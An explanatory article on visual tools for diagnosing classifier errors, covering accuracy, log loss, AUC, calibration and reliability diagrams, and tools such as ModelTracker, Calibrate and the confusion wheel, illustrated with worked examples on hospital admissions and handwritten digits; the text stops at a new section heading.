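# How visual tools show where a classifier predicts poorly, and what explanations of single cases reveal

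## What a classifier's accuracy leaves out

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify an email as spam or not spam, or a patient as needing hospital admission or not. Developers usually sum up a classifier's performance by its accuracy, the share of cases it assigns to the right class. An accuracy of 0.9 means that the classifier got one case in ten wrong, but it does not show which cases those were or why the errors occurred. Visual analytics tools plot a classifier's output case by case, highlight the cases it predicts poorly, and attach an explanation of what drove each of those predictions.

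### From features to predictions

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) built a tool of this kind with a doctor and a machine learning expert at the NYU Langone Medical Center, and describe it in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*. Doctors in the emergency department there either admit patients or send them home. Preparing a bed takes about two hours, while the patient waits in the emergency room, so an early prediction of admission would let staff start preparing the bed sooner.

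The features of a case are the recorded properties that the classifier uses to make its prediction. Here there were 398 features, each recording whether doctors had ordered a particular medication for the patient. The true label is the class recorded for the case, here whether the hospital admitted the patient. It is called "true" by convention, even though records contain mistakes.

Training adjusts a classifier until its output fits the true labels of a set of cases, the training data. A classifier can fit these labels closely by memorising individual cases, which does not help with new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and measure performance on these held-out data. Krause and colleagues trained on 1,196 patients and held out 4,784. Held-out cases from the same hospital do not show how well the classifier would do elsewhere. In *Performance evaluation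 of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call a test on the same population internal validation and a test on patients from another place, period or setting external validation.

Many classifiers first compute a prediction score, a number from 0 to 1 that people often read as the probability of the class in question. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, with cases that score above it going into the positive class (here, "admitted") and the rest into the negative class. *Metrics and scoring*, the evaluation guide for the machine learning library scikit-learn, treats predicting and decision making as separate steps. In its example, a forecast gives the probability of rain, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is a separate step. Accuracy depends only on the decision, so it ignores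 how far the score is above or below the threshold.

### Ten patients, four errors

Suppose that a classifier has scored ten emergency patients for admission, and that the threshold is 0.5.

| Patient | Score | True label | Prediction | Result | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | admitted | admitted | true positive | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | sent home | admitted | false positive | 2.30 |
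| 3 | 0.80 | admitted | admitted | true positive | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.70 | admitted | admitted | true positive | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.55 | sent home | admitted | false positive | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.45 | admitted | sent home | false negative | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.30 | sent home | sent home | true negative | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.20 | sent home | sent home | true negative | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.10 | sent home | sent home | true negative | 0.11 |
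| 10 | 0.05 | admitted | sent home | false negative | 3.00 |

A confusion matrix counts the cases in each combination of prediction and true label. This one holds three true positives (TP), two false positives (FP), two false negatives (FN) and three true negatives (TN). The common measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / all cases, here 6/10 = 0.6.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted admissions that took place, here 3/5 = 0.6.
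- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual admissions that the classifier caught, also 3/5 = 0.6.

That all three come to 0.6 is an accident of the example.

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier also classifies patient 6 correctly, and accuracy rises to 0.7. At 0.6, it gets patient 5 right instead, with the same gain. Correcting patient 2 or patient 10 would take a much larger change. Patient 2 would require a threshold of 0.90 or above, and the classifier would then miss patients 3, 4 and 6 as well as patient 10. Patient 10 would require a threshold below 0.05, and the classifier would then admit everybody.

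The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all possible pairs of one admitted patient and one patient sent home in which the admitted patient has the higher score. Five admitted patients and five sent home make 25 pairs. Patient 1 outscores all five of those sent home, patients 3 and 4 outscore four each, patient 6 outscores three and patient 10 none. The admitted patient therefore scores higher in 16 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.64. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the scores cannot tell the groups apart, and 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Eight of the nine misordered pairs involve patient 2 or patient 10.

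Developers also use AUC to check whether a classifier has memorised its training data. The neural network that Krause and colleagues studied had an AUC of 0.85 on its training data and 0.80 on the held-out patients. A much wider gap would have been a warning sign. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all ten scores were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.64, even though every score would fall below a threshold of 0.5 and every patient would be sent home.

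Logarithmic loss, or log loss, uses the score itself. For a case with true label y (1 for admitted, 0 for sent home) and score p, it is

L = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

which reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the score that the true label received. Patient 10 was an admission scored at 0.05, so the loss is −ln(0.05), about 3.0. Patient 2 went home, an outcome to which the classifier had left a score of 0.10, and the loss is about 2.3. For patients 5 and 6 the true label received 0.45, and each loses 0.8.

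The four errors count equally toward accuracy, but they fall into two very different pairs. The errors for patients 2 and 10 are confident errors, wrong predictions with scores far from the threshold, and together they account for nearly two thirds of the total loss. The mean loss over all ten patients is 0.82; without these two, it would be 0.36. A classifier that gave every patient a score of 0.5 would have a lower mean loss, 0.69, than this one, even though it could not rank any patient above another.

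Log loss also reveals poor predictions that a change of threshold can hide. At a threshold of 0.4, patient 6 counts as a correct prediction, but the score is still 0.45 and the loss is still 0.8. The case is still poorly predicted because its true label received a low score, whether or not the final prediction was wrong.

The two pairs call for different responses. A score of 0.55 means that the features barely separate the outcomes, so errors at that level are no surprise. When a patient with a score of 0.05 is admitted, the record may be wrong, the reason for admission may not appear among the features, or the training data may have held few similar patients. The error may also be due to chance. If scores agree with observed frequencies, a property known as calibration, one in twenty patients scored at 0.05 will be admitted. Somebody has to look at the patient's record to find out which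 explanation applies, because the number 3.0 doesn't distinguish between them.

### Errors of unequal cost

Errors differ in their consequences as well as in their scores. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They used the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. ADNEX produced 414 true positives, 296 true negatives, 164 false positives and 20 false negatives, an accuracy of 0.79. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the 164 false positives lower it far more than the 20 missed cancers do. If each missed cancer counts nine times as much as a false positive, as the threshold implies, the missed cancers slightly outweigh the false positives.

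Accuracy can fall even when the scores improve, so choosing between two versions of a model by accuracy can mean keeping the worse scores. ADNEX had been underestimating risk in these women, and Van Calster and colleagues corrected its scores to fit the observed frequencies better. Log loss and recall improved, but precision and accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, as expected when higher scores put more benign tumours above it.

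Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. In the admission data, 27% of the held-out patients were admitted, so a rule that predicts no admissions would be 73% accurate but miss every admitted patient. Some researchers also distrust AUC when one class is rare, arguing that it doesn't reflect how hard it is to get both good precision and good recall. Van Calster and colleagues reject that argument on the grounds that AUC measures ordering, and that no measure of ordering can capture the consequences of errors, which are a separate matter.

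They also insist that the threshold should depend on the medical consequences of each kind of error. Krause and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors, which in effect treats an unneeded bed as equally bad as a missed admission. That is a defensible default for exploring a model, but it would need to be justified before being used to run an emergency department.

### From summary numbers to displays

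Better measures therefore help, but they still summarize a dataset. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the usual metrics as often too aggregated to show practitioners performance in finer detail. Graphs can have the same limitation. An ROC curve doesn't show individual patients, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that even the thresholds are hard to see in it. They list a plot of the scores for each outcome separately among the few items essential to report, and the journal version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats the recommendation. Such a plot at least shows whether some admitted patients received scores at the wrong end of the scale.

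Visual analytics also lets the viewer act on the plot. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines the field as combining automated analysis with interactive visualisation for understanding, reasoning and decision making on large and complex data. In practice, the computer scores, sorts and groups the cases, and a person selects a bar or point, sees the cases it represents and decides what to examine next.

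Practice has been slow to follow. *VibE* (2025) presents a tool for analysing errors in computer vision models. Before using it, four of the experts had only reported metrics for the groups on which a model did badly, and two others had used basic charts. With it, all the participants in the case study compared predictions with true labels, and poorly predicted samples with well predicted ones. One obstacle is that developers usually have to stop building a model to examine its errors, as Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) had earlier noted in *ModelTracker*. They combined summary statistics and individual cases in one display, and practitioners who had it for six months used it often and throughout their work.

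An analyst using a visual tool starts by comparing the classifier's scores with the true labels to find cases, or groups of cases, that it predicts poorly. The analyst then asks for an instance-level explanation, which describes what led the model to its prediction in one case. The workflow of Krause and colleagues follows this order, moving from outcomes to explanations to the raw records of the patients concerned. The last step, drawing conclusions about the model, is the least reliable, because patient 10 may belong to a type of patient whom the classifier regularly misjudges or may be an isolated case.

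### The developer and the clinician

A developer debugging a model can look at single predictions for held-out cases whose outcomes are known. The developer can sort these cases by log loss, go directly to patients 2 and 10, and investigate what went wrong in order to change the data or the model. A clinician also looks at single predictions, but has only one patient and one score, and doesn't yet know the outcome. The model gave patient 1 a score of 0.95 and patient 2 a score of 0.90, and a clinician couldn't tell from these scores that one of the predictions is wrong.

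The same divide applies to the metrics. Recall is calculated among patients known to have had the outcome, a group that only a developer with true labels can identify. Precision is calculated among patients the classifier predicted would have the outcome, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it more clinically relevant because it starts from the prediction. But precision is still an average over every patient above the threshold, and the doctor has to decide about one of them.

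Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in practice in late 2024. Their study showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations of individual predictions from a model that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. At the bedside, an explanation has to help someone judge whether to rely on a prediction that nobody can yet check.

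The roles of developer and user overlap. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and distinguished model builders, model breakers and model consumers. People in these different roles did much of the work of understanding a model together. Krause and colleagues likewise wanted doctors to help diagnose a model's problems before it came into use, by checking whether its decisions were plausible given medical knowledge. A doctor who does this examines past cases with known outcomes, as a developer would, but on shift the same doctor has no true label to compare with a new patient's score of 0.90.

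## Plotting scores against true labels for two classes

When outcomes are available, a developer can draw a class-probability plot, which places each case along an axis by its score for a class and usually colours it by its true label. ModelTracker, a tool by Amershi and colleagues, draws each case as a small box and stacks boxes with similar scores in a column. It puts the errors at the bottom of each column, nearest the axis, so a viewer can find them by scanning along the axis however tall the columns become.

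### Ten boxes on a score axis

The plot for the same ten emergency patients has scores rising from left to right and the threshold at 0.5. Admitted patients have blue boxes, and patients sent home have orange ones. Errors sit on the axis, below any correct predictions in the same column. Between 0 and 0.2, patient 10 (blue) is on the axis, with patients 8 and 9 (orange) above. Patient 7 is a single orange box at 0.3. Patients 6 (blue) and 5 (orange) are both errors, one just below the threshold and the other just above it. Patients 4 and 3 form a blue column further right, and at the far right patient 2 (orange) is beneath patient 1 (blue).

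A perfect classifier would put all the orange boxes to the left of the threshold and all the blue ones to the right. The two confident errors are easy to spot here because patient 10 is a blue box at the far left and patient 2 is an orange box at the far right.

A viewer can also find precision and recall at any threshold by imagining a vertical line there and counting boxes. Precision is the share of boxes to the right of the line that are blue, and recall is the share of all blue boxes that are to the right of the line.

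| Threshold | Boxes to the right | Blue boxes to the right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A precision-recall curve contains the same numbers, but the boxes also show which patients produce them. Recall stays at 0.8 as the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.05 because patient 10 is the only blue box still missing.

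With thousands of cases, individual boxes become too small to see, so a histogram is more practical. Krause and colleagues use a mirrored one for their hospital admission model. Bars above the axis count patients the hospital admitted, and bars below it count patients sent home. The scores run from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, to match the order of cells in the confusion matrix, and a vertical line marks the threshold of 0.531. Errors, marked by hatching, therefore lie below the axis to the left of the line and above it to the right. (In one sentence, Krause and colleagues describe the direction of the bars as the predicted label, but the hatching makes sense only if it is the true label, as in the caption.) The bars show how errors are distributed across the scores, but they don't show each patient separately.

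Violin plots replace the bars with a smooth outline for each outcome, which is wider at scores that more cases share. Van Calster and colleagues drew them for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Most benign tumours had very low scores, while the malignant ones were spread across moderate and high scores without such a sharp peak. The plot gives a good idea of how well the model separates the two groups, but does not show which women it misjudged.

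### What a box's position suggests

In ModelTracker, a debugging tool, the position of a poorly predicted case gives a first idea of what went wrong. A confident error often comes from a wrong label. If most of the training labels are right, the classifier learns the general pattern, so a patient who fits it but was recorded with the opposite label ends up at the wrong end of the axis.

Confident errors also occur by chance. When a score of 0.05 is accurate, the hospital still admits one in twenty of the patients who receive it. A developer who relabelled those admitted patients without checking would erase real exceptions and make the classifier appear to perform better.

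Overfitting causes the opposite problem. A classifier that has memorised its training data has also memorised the wrong labels, so mislabelled training cases lie at the end of the axis that matches their colour, where nobody thinks to check them. Plotting held-out cases avoids this, but a developer who keeps adjusting the model until the held-out errors disappear will gradually overfit to those cases too.

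Cases with similar features but opposite labels suggest that the data lack a feature. ModelTracker helps users find them by drawing lines from a selected box to its five nearest neighbours, the cases with the most similar features. For example, if patients 5 and 6 received almost the same medications but the hospital admitted only one of them, something outside the medication list probably explains the difference. Adding it to the data might separate the two patients.

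The lines are more informative when the features measure similarity well. Most patients in the admission data receive only a few of the recorded drugs. Two patients who each received two drugs, with none in common, still agree on 394 of the 398 features, so a simple count of differences would make them close neighbours. Even truly similar patients may have different outcomes for reasons that no recorded feature could capture. In that case, a search for a feature that explains the difference will either fail or find one that fits these patients by chance.

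A case with nothing similar nearby suggests that the data include too few cases like it. ModelTracker marks outliers using a cut-off of two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average). Any such rule will mark some ordinary cases. On a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of cases lie more than two standard deviations above the average, which would be over 100 of the 4,784 held-out patients in the admission data.

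Isolated cases can also look like wrong labels. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites research that attributes overconfidence far from the training data to rectified linear units, a component of most modern neural networks. A patient unlike any in the training data may therefore receive an unjustified score near 0 or 1. If the prediction is wrong, the patient's box looks the same as a mislabelled patient's. It helps to check the neighbours first, because a confident error among many similar cases that the classifier gets right is more likely to come from a wrong label.

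### What practitioners did with ModelTracker

For six months, Amershi and colleagues followed practitioners who were building real models. The practitioners used ModelTracker often, which suggests that it suited everyday work but doesn't show whether it improved their models.

A controlled experiment compared ModelTracker with traditional debugging tools. Participants preferred ModelTracker, and Amershi and colleagues report no loss in model performance.

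Finding no loss in performance is a reason to let developers use the tool they like better, but it doesn't establish that seeing individual cases leads to better classifiers. The case for ModelTracker therefore rests mostly on the field study, in which practitioners used it at every stage of building a model.

### When the scores themselves are off

All of these clues depend on where a case lies along the axis, and a classifier can put cases in the right order but in the wrong places. Suppose a second classifier makes the ten patients' scores more extreme by raising the odds of each original score, p / (1 − p), to the fifth power and converting the result back to a score. The order of the patients, the AUC and every prediction at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. But patient 5 moves from 0.55 to 0.73 and patient 6 from 0.45 to 0.27. These two borderline cases now look like fairly confident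 errors, and a developer might start searching their records for mistakes.

ADNEX had this problem in practice. Its AUC in the 894 women was 0.91, so it ordered the tumours well, but Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its scores predicted. The spread of the scores was about right, and the model underestimated risk across almost the whole range. On a class-probability plot of these women, most boxes would lie too far to the left.

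A single case cannot show whether scores are calibrated. A score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the hospital admits the patient and by 0.7 if the patient goes home. But if ten patients score 0.7 and the hospital admits seven, the scores match the observed frequency exactly, as Lane points out. Since real scores are rarely identical, analysts check calibration on groups of cases with similar scores.

The usual display is the reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score and plots each bin as a point, with its mean score on the horizontal axis and its share of positive cases on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. If a point is below the diagonal, the scores in that bin are too high; if it is above, they are too low.

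Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − s_b|,

where N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, o_b the share of them that are positive and s_b their mean score. For the ten patients and five bins of equal width, with a score on a boundary going into the lower bin, the calculation is as follows.

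| Scores | Patients | Mean score | Share admitted | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 8, 9, 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3, 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1, 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.085 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.23. The middle bin contributes nothing, even though the classifier misclassifies both patients in it, because the two errors cancel out.

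The choice of bins strongly affects the ECE. With a single bin, the mean score of the ten patients is 0.5 and the share admitted is also 0.5, so the ECE is 0. It rises to 0.18 with two bins and 0.39 with ten. Ten patients are far too few for a serious estimate, and a bin containing one patient can't lie on the diagonal unless the score is exactly 0 or 1. But larger datasets have the same problem in a milder form. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) plots a classifier trained on breast cancer data, and its calibration looks very different with ten bins than with eight. For another model, bins of equal width showed poor calibration between 0.5 and 0.9, while bins with equal numbers of cases made the same scores look well calibrated.

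### Diagrams that depend less on bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, derive the bins from the data. Their method assumes only that the event never becomes less likely as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each case in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a lower share of positives than the bin before it, the method merges the two, until the share no longer falls from any bin to the next.

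Among the ten patients, patient 10 comes first and was admitted, but the next three were sent home, so the method merges all four into a bin with a share admitted of 0.25. Patients 6 and 5 form a second bin at 0.5. Patients 4 and 3 were admitted but patient 2 was sent home, so these three merge into a bin at 0.67. Patient 1 remains alone at 1. The method sets the number of bins and their boundaries, which removes an arbitrary choice. The small sample still leaves uncertainty, since the last bin contains only one patient.

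*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) adopts this kind of plot, together with the consistency bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced. The bands show how far the curve could deviate by chance if the model were perfectly calibrated, so a curve inside them gives no reason to distrust the scores. The paper's example compares models that predict whether traps in urban apartments will catch any cockroaches. One model ignores all features and gives every apartment the same probability, the overall frequency, so it is well calibrated but cannot tell apartments apart. Another separates the apartments better but is underconfident about those where the traps catch nothing. A third model accounts separately for apartments without cockroaches. Its curve stays within the bands, and it produces a wider range of scores.

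The first of these models shows why a classifier shouldn't be judged by its reliability diagram alone. Its weakness would be obvious on a class-probability plot, because every box would lie in one column with the two colours mixed. The two displays therefore work best together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of confidence in language models' answers, combines them in one figure, with a smoothed reliability curve above two overlaid histograms of confidence, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The curve's width varies with the number of answers at each confidence level, so readers can see which parts are based on little data. However, smoothing brings back an arbitrary choice about how wide a range of scores to average over.

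Better calibration can also make the search for wrong labels more reliable. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) argues this, starting from the observation that the confidences of off-the-shelf classifiers are often unreliable. The usual remedy is to fit a correction on a separate set of labelled cases and apply it to the scores. In a class-probability plot, this moves the boxes to their corrected positions before the viewer looks for any that are out of place.

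### A good diagram can hide a badly scored group

Errors can cancel out between groups of patients as well as within a bin. Suppose that a classifier gives 100 patients a score of 0.7 and that 70 of them are admitted. Their point lies on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0. But suppose that 36 of the 40 patients over 65 are admitted (0.9), compared with 34 of the 60 younger patients (0.57). The score is then 0.2 too low for the older patients and 0.13 too high for the younger ones, and the overall diagram shows neither error.

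Xenopoulos and colleagues built an interactive tool, also called Calibrate, to find such groups. It shows a reliability diagram above a histogram of the scores. Users can select a range of scores to see the cases in it, with their features and a confusion matrix. They can also select a range of a feature, such as age, to get a separate reliability diagram for that group. To avoid fixed bins, the tool can also train a small second model to predict the true label from the score alone and plot its output as a curve.

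The main example uses the COMPAS data, records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. Three models trained on these data predict reoffending from a defendant's sex, type of charge and earlier offences. Overall, all three looked well calibrated, except that one, a random forest, gave scores that were too extreme at both ends. Among defendants whose scores from this model averaged about 0.9, only about 75% had reoffended.

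The researchers inspected the cases in these ranges, suspected that age was a factor and drew a new diagram for defendants aged 45 and over. All three models' scores were consistently too high for that group. The models did not have age as a feature, so they could not give an older defendant a lower score than a younger one with the same record. After the researchers added age, calibration in the older group improved with little change in accuracy.

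The cases themselves were weak evidence that age mattered, because the average age was 33 in the range where the random forest's scores were too high and 35 in the range where they were too low. The separate diagram for older defendants settled the question, but someone had to think of age before drawing it. The four practitioners whom Xenopoulos and colleagues interviewed before designing the tool also chose their groups by hand, using their knowledge of the subject. When they found a badly calibrated group, they mostly looked for new features rather than correcting the scores.

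The same four people later tried the tool and liked it, particularly for creating groups quickly. One of them mistook the steps in the learned curve for real changes in calibration and found a smoother version clearer. Xenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a quantitative user study, so their work shows that the tool can reveal a hidden problem but not how often users would find one.

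Analysts who don't know which groups to check can use a grouping diagram, which Lane describes as uncommon. A computer splits the cases in each bin into two groups by their features, choosing the split that makes the observed shares differ most, and the diagram plots both groups. When analysts have a list of groups, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates the ECE separately for each and reports the largest. For the 100 patients scored at 0.7, the largest group ECE would be 0.2, while the overall ECE would be 0. This measure counts small groups as much as large ones, but a small group can also have the largest ECE by chance.

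That work aims for multicalibration, which means calibration within many overlapping groups at once. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta has applied to hundreds of models in production. In tests on more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86.0% of them and log loss for 88.7%. In 24 of 27 live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that applies the same correction curve to all cases. A single curve cannot fix the example above, because a score of 0.7 needs to go up for older patients and down for younger ones.

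Van Calster and colleagues call a model strongly calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies for every combination of features. They consider this unachievable in practice and suggest checking selected groups instead. For example, they plot the calibration of the ADNEX model separately for women before and after menopause.

Even if a model passes these checks, they don't show which single predictions deserve trust. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) stresses that calibration is a guarantee about a population, and that a well-calibrated model may give the same 0.7 to an easy case and a hard one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates three possible sources of error: the scores may be miscalibrated, they may lump together cases with different chances of the outcome, or the outcome may be uncertain however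 good the model is. A correction curve can deal with miscalibration. Separating lumped cases requires a model that makes better use of the features, or new features, such as age in the COMPAS example. If the outcome itself is uncertain, some boxes will remain on the wrong side of the threshold whatever the developer does.

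## Showing label distributions and probabilities for many classes

With two classes, one score per case is enough, because the other class's score is 1 minus that score. A classifier of handwritten digits gives each image ten scores, one for each digit, which usually add up to 1. It predicts the digit with the highest score. There is no fixed threshold, so a digit with a score of 0.35 is predicted if the other nine scores are lower.

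The usual display for many classes is a larger confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted class. Each row shows the distribution of predicted labels for the cases of one class, with correct predictions on the diagonal. But the matrix records only the predicted class for each case, not the scores. Suppose a classifier has scored four images, and only the digits 3, 5, 8 and 9 received noticeable scores.

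| Image | True label | Score for 3 | Score for 5 | Score for 8 | Score for 9 | Prediction | Rank of true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 5 | 2 |

Images A and B are both in row 5, column 3 of the matrix. The classifier almost got A right, but it was confidently wrong about B, giving the true label a probability of only 0.01. Log loss separates the two (0.78 for A, 4.6 for B), but it doesn't show which digit got the highest probability or how close the others were.

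### The rank of the true class

The last column of the table gives the position of the true label among the classifier's guesses. Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues (2014), in *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*, define the rank of class j for case i as

r(i, j) = (number of classes with a higher score than p_ij) + 1,

where p_ij is the score of case i for class j. They plotted the ranks of the true labels for 10,992 handwritten digits. If second guesses counted, the classifier would gain 8.3% of the cases, about 910 digits. Another 11.3%, about 1,240 digits, failed with little prospect of improvement from that classifier.

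The 8.3% is an upper limit. To reach it, a developer would need to know which first guesses are wrong, since switching every prediction to the second guess would make all the correct ones wrong. Rank also doesn't show how close the probabilities were. A true label in second place may have a probability of 0.46 against 0.48 for the first guess, or 0.02 against 0.97, and a small adjustment is likely to correct only the closer case.

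A classifier's second guess can be useful in itself, for example when a person picks from a short list. The evaluation software in *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) therefore draws separate confusion matrices for the top guess and the top three guesses.

### The confusion wheel

Alsallakh and colleagues designed the confusion wheel to put the scores back into the display. It is a ring with one sector for each class, and each sector contains a histogram of the scores for that class.

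In the histogram for the digit 5, 5 is the positive class and every other digit is negative, so each image is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative for 5. Image C is a true positive, D is a false positive, and A and B are false negatives. For the digit 3, A and B are false positives. Every misclassified image appears as an error in two sectors because it is a false negative for its true digit and a false positive for the predicted one.

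The next step is to sort each of the four groups into bins by score. If X_j is one of the groups for class j, and b is the number of bins, then bin k contains

X_jk = {i in X_j : (k − 1)/b < p_ij ≤ k/b},

with scores of exactly 0 going into the first bin. With ten bins, A (0.46) and D (0.50) share the fifth bin for the digit 5, C is in the eighth and B in the first. The wheel stacks the groups in different colours, with low scores near the centre and high scores near the rim. A circle marks a score of 0.5. Beyond it a class always wins, because the others share less than half, so only true and false positives can appear there.

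Finally, curved bands called chords link classes that the classifier confuses. In a chord between the digits 3 and 5, the width at 3 represents the 5s that the classifier labelled 3, and the width at 5 represents the 3s that it labelled 5, so the two ends can differ in width. The software orders the sectors to keep thick chords short, which places classes that are often confused near each other. For the handwritten digits, the chords showed frequent confusion among 1, 2 and 7.

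Clicking on a chord lists the images it represents. One 5 that the classifier had labelled 8 was written as an eastern Arabic numeral, and another image didn't resemble any digit. Adjusting the classifier's settings would not be a sensible response to either image.

The histograms also showed that the classifier's high scores for the digit 5 were usually wrong, which a confusion matrix could not show. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent within each class. For the digit 5, 48% of its predictions had scores of 0.9 or more, and only a quarter of those were correct. For 4 and 6, at least 98% of its predictions had scores that high. Across all digits, the naive Bayes model gave 88.9% of images a winning score of at least 0.9, compared with 50.7% for a neural network, whose accuracy rose steadily with its scores.

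Katehara, Beauxis-Aussalet and Alsallakh (2017), in *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior*, found the same pattern. The features are the coordinates of eight points along the pen stroke. The likely reason they give for the pattern is that naive Bayes ignores how these points lie relative to one another, even though a digit's shape depends on it.

Some patterns in a histogram come from the algorithm rather than the digits. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier scores each class by how many of the k most similar training cases have that label. With k = 2, the scores for the digit 5 form three peaks, for images with two, one or no neighbours labelled 5. A viewer who didn't know this might mistake the peaks for three styles of handwriting.

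Katehara and colleagues also replaced the ring with ordinary bar charts in a tool called Classilist. In one display, almost all the images that scored between 0.2 and 0.4 for the digit 5 were 5s that the classifier had missed. The researchers concluded that giving 5 more weight would correct these without creating false positives. That conclusion is doubtful, because Classilist leaves out true negatives by default. A 3 that scored 0.3 for 5 would be missing from the chart, and the extra weight might turn it into a false positive.

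### What the wrong cases have in common

An analyst who finds a cluster of errors in the wheel can select it and compare its features with those of other cases. The feature view draws a box plot of each feature for each of the four groups and ranks the features by how well they separate two of them, such as false negatives from true negatives. One option is to rank by Welch's t-statistic,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

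where m is a group's mean, v its variance (the square of the standard deviation) and n its number of cases. (Alsallakh and colleagues print the variances squared, apparently by mistake.) Features with the smallest p-values come first. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups really had the same mean.

A feature can have a small p-value and still separate the groups poorly. For example, if two groups of 400 images have means of 50 and 53 on some coordinate, both with a standard deviation of 15, the t-statistic has a magnitude of 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.005. But if both distributions are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the means puts only 54% of the images on the right side, barely better than chance.

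The ranking can also miss a useful feature. The true negatives for the digit 7 include nine other digits, some of which may have low values and others high values on a coordinate where the missed 7s are in the middle. The means are then close and t is small, although a middle range would pick out the 7s. Alsallakh and colleagues ran into such a case and added measures that compare whole distributions. One of them is

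F = Σ h₁(b) × h₁(b) / (h₁(b) + h₂(b)),

where h₁(b) and h₂(b) are the numbers of cases from the two groups in bin b of the feature's histogram. A bin with 30 missed 7s and 10 true negatives contributes 30 × 0.75 = 22.5. Features score highly if many of the missed 7s lie in bins with few other digits.

Both measures cover only one feature at a time. For missed 8s with scores between 0.1 and 0.3, a scatterplot of two features was needed to separate about 76% of them from all but 13 of the true negatives. Neither measure shows that the classifier used a feature, because a feature may differ between right and wrong cases without having influenced any prediction.

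The analyst can turn a difference into a correction rule. In one example, the rule changed the label to 7 for any image that scored between 0.1 and 0.3 for that digit and had a value between 20 and 60 on the eighth vertical coordinate. On the displayed data, this corrected 591 images and mislabeled 13 that had been right, raising accuracy by 6.57 percentage points. On the remaining fifth of the data, it corrected 141 and mislabeled 3, a gain of 6.28 points.

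These gains are large partly because the classifier, trained on only 100 images, was weak. The test is also not fully independent, because the tool updates the results on both sets of data whenever the analyst moves the rule's limits, so the analyst can tune the rule to the held-out images as well. Two of the machine learning experts who saw the tool advised against such rules because of overfitting, and Alsallakh and colleagues agree that improving the classifier itself is better where possible.

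The evidence that the wheel helps in practice is informal. Experts from an industrial partner used it on about 40,000 cases that they had sorted into ten classes with hand-written rules. They found a rule with too little weight and another that used the wrong feature, and corrected their system, but nobody measured the improvement. The wheel also takes time to learn. Half an hour into the presentation, one expert asked what the histograms meant.

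### Squares

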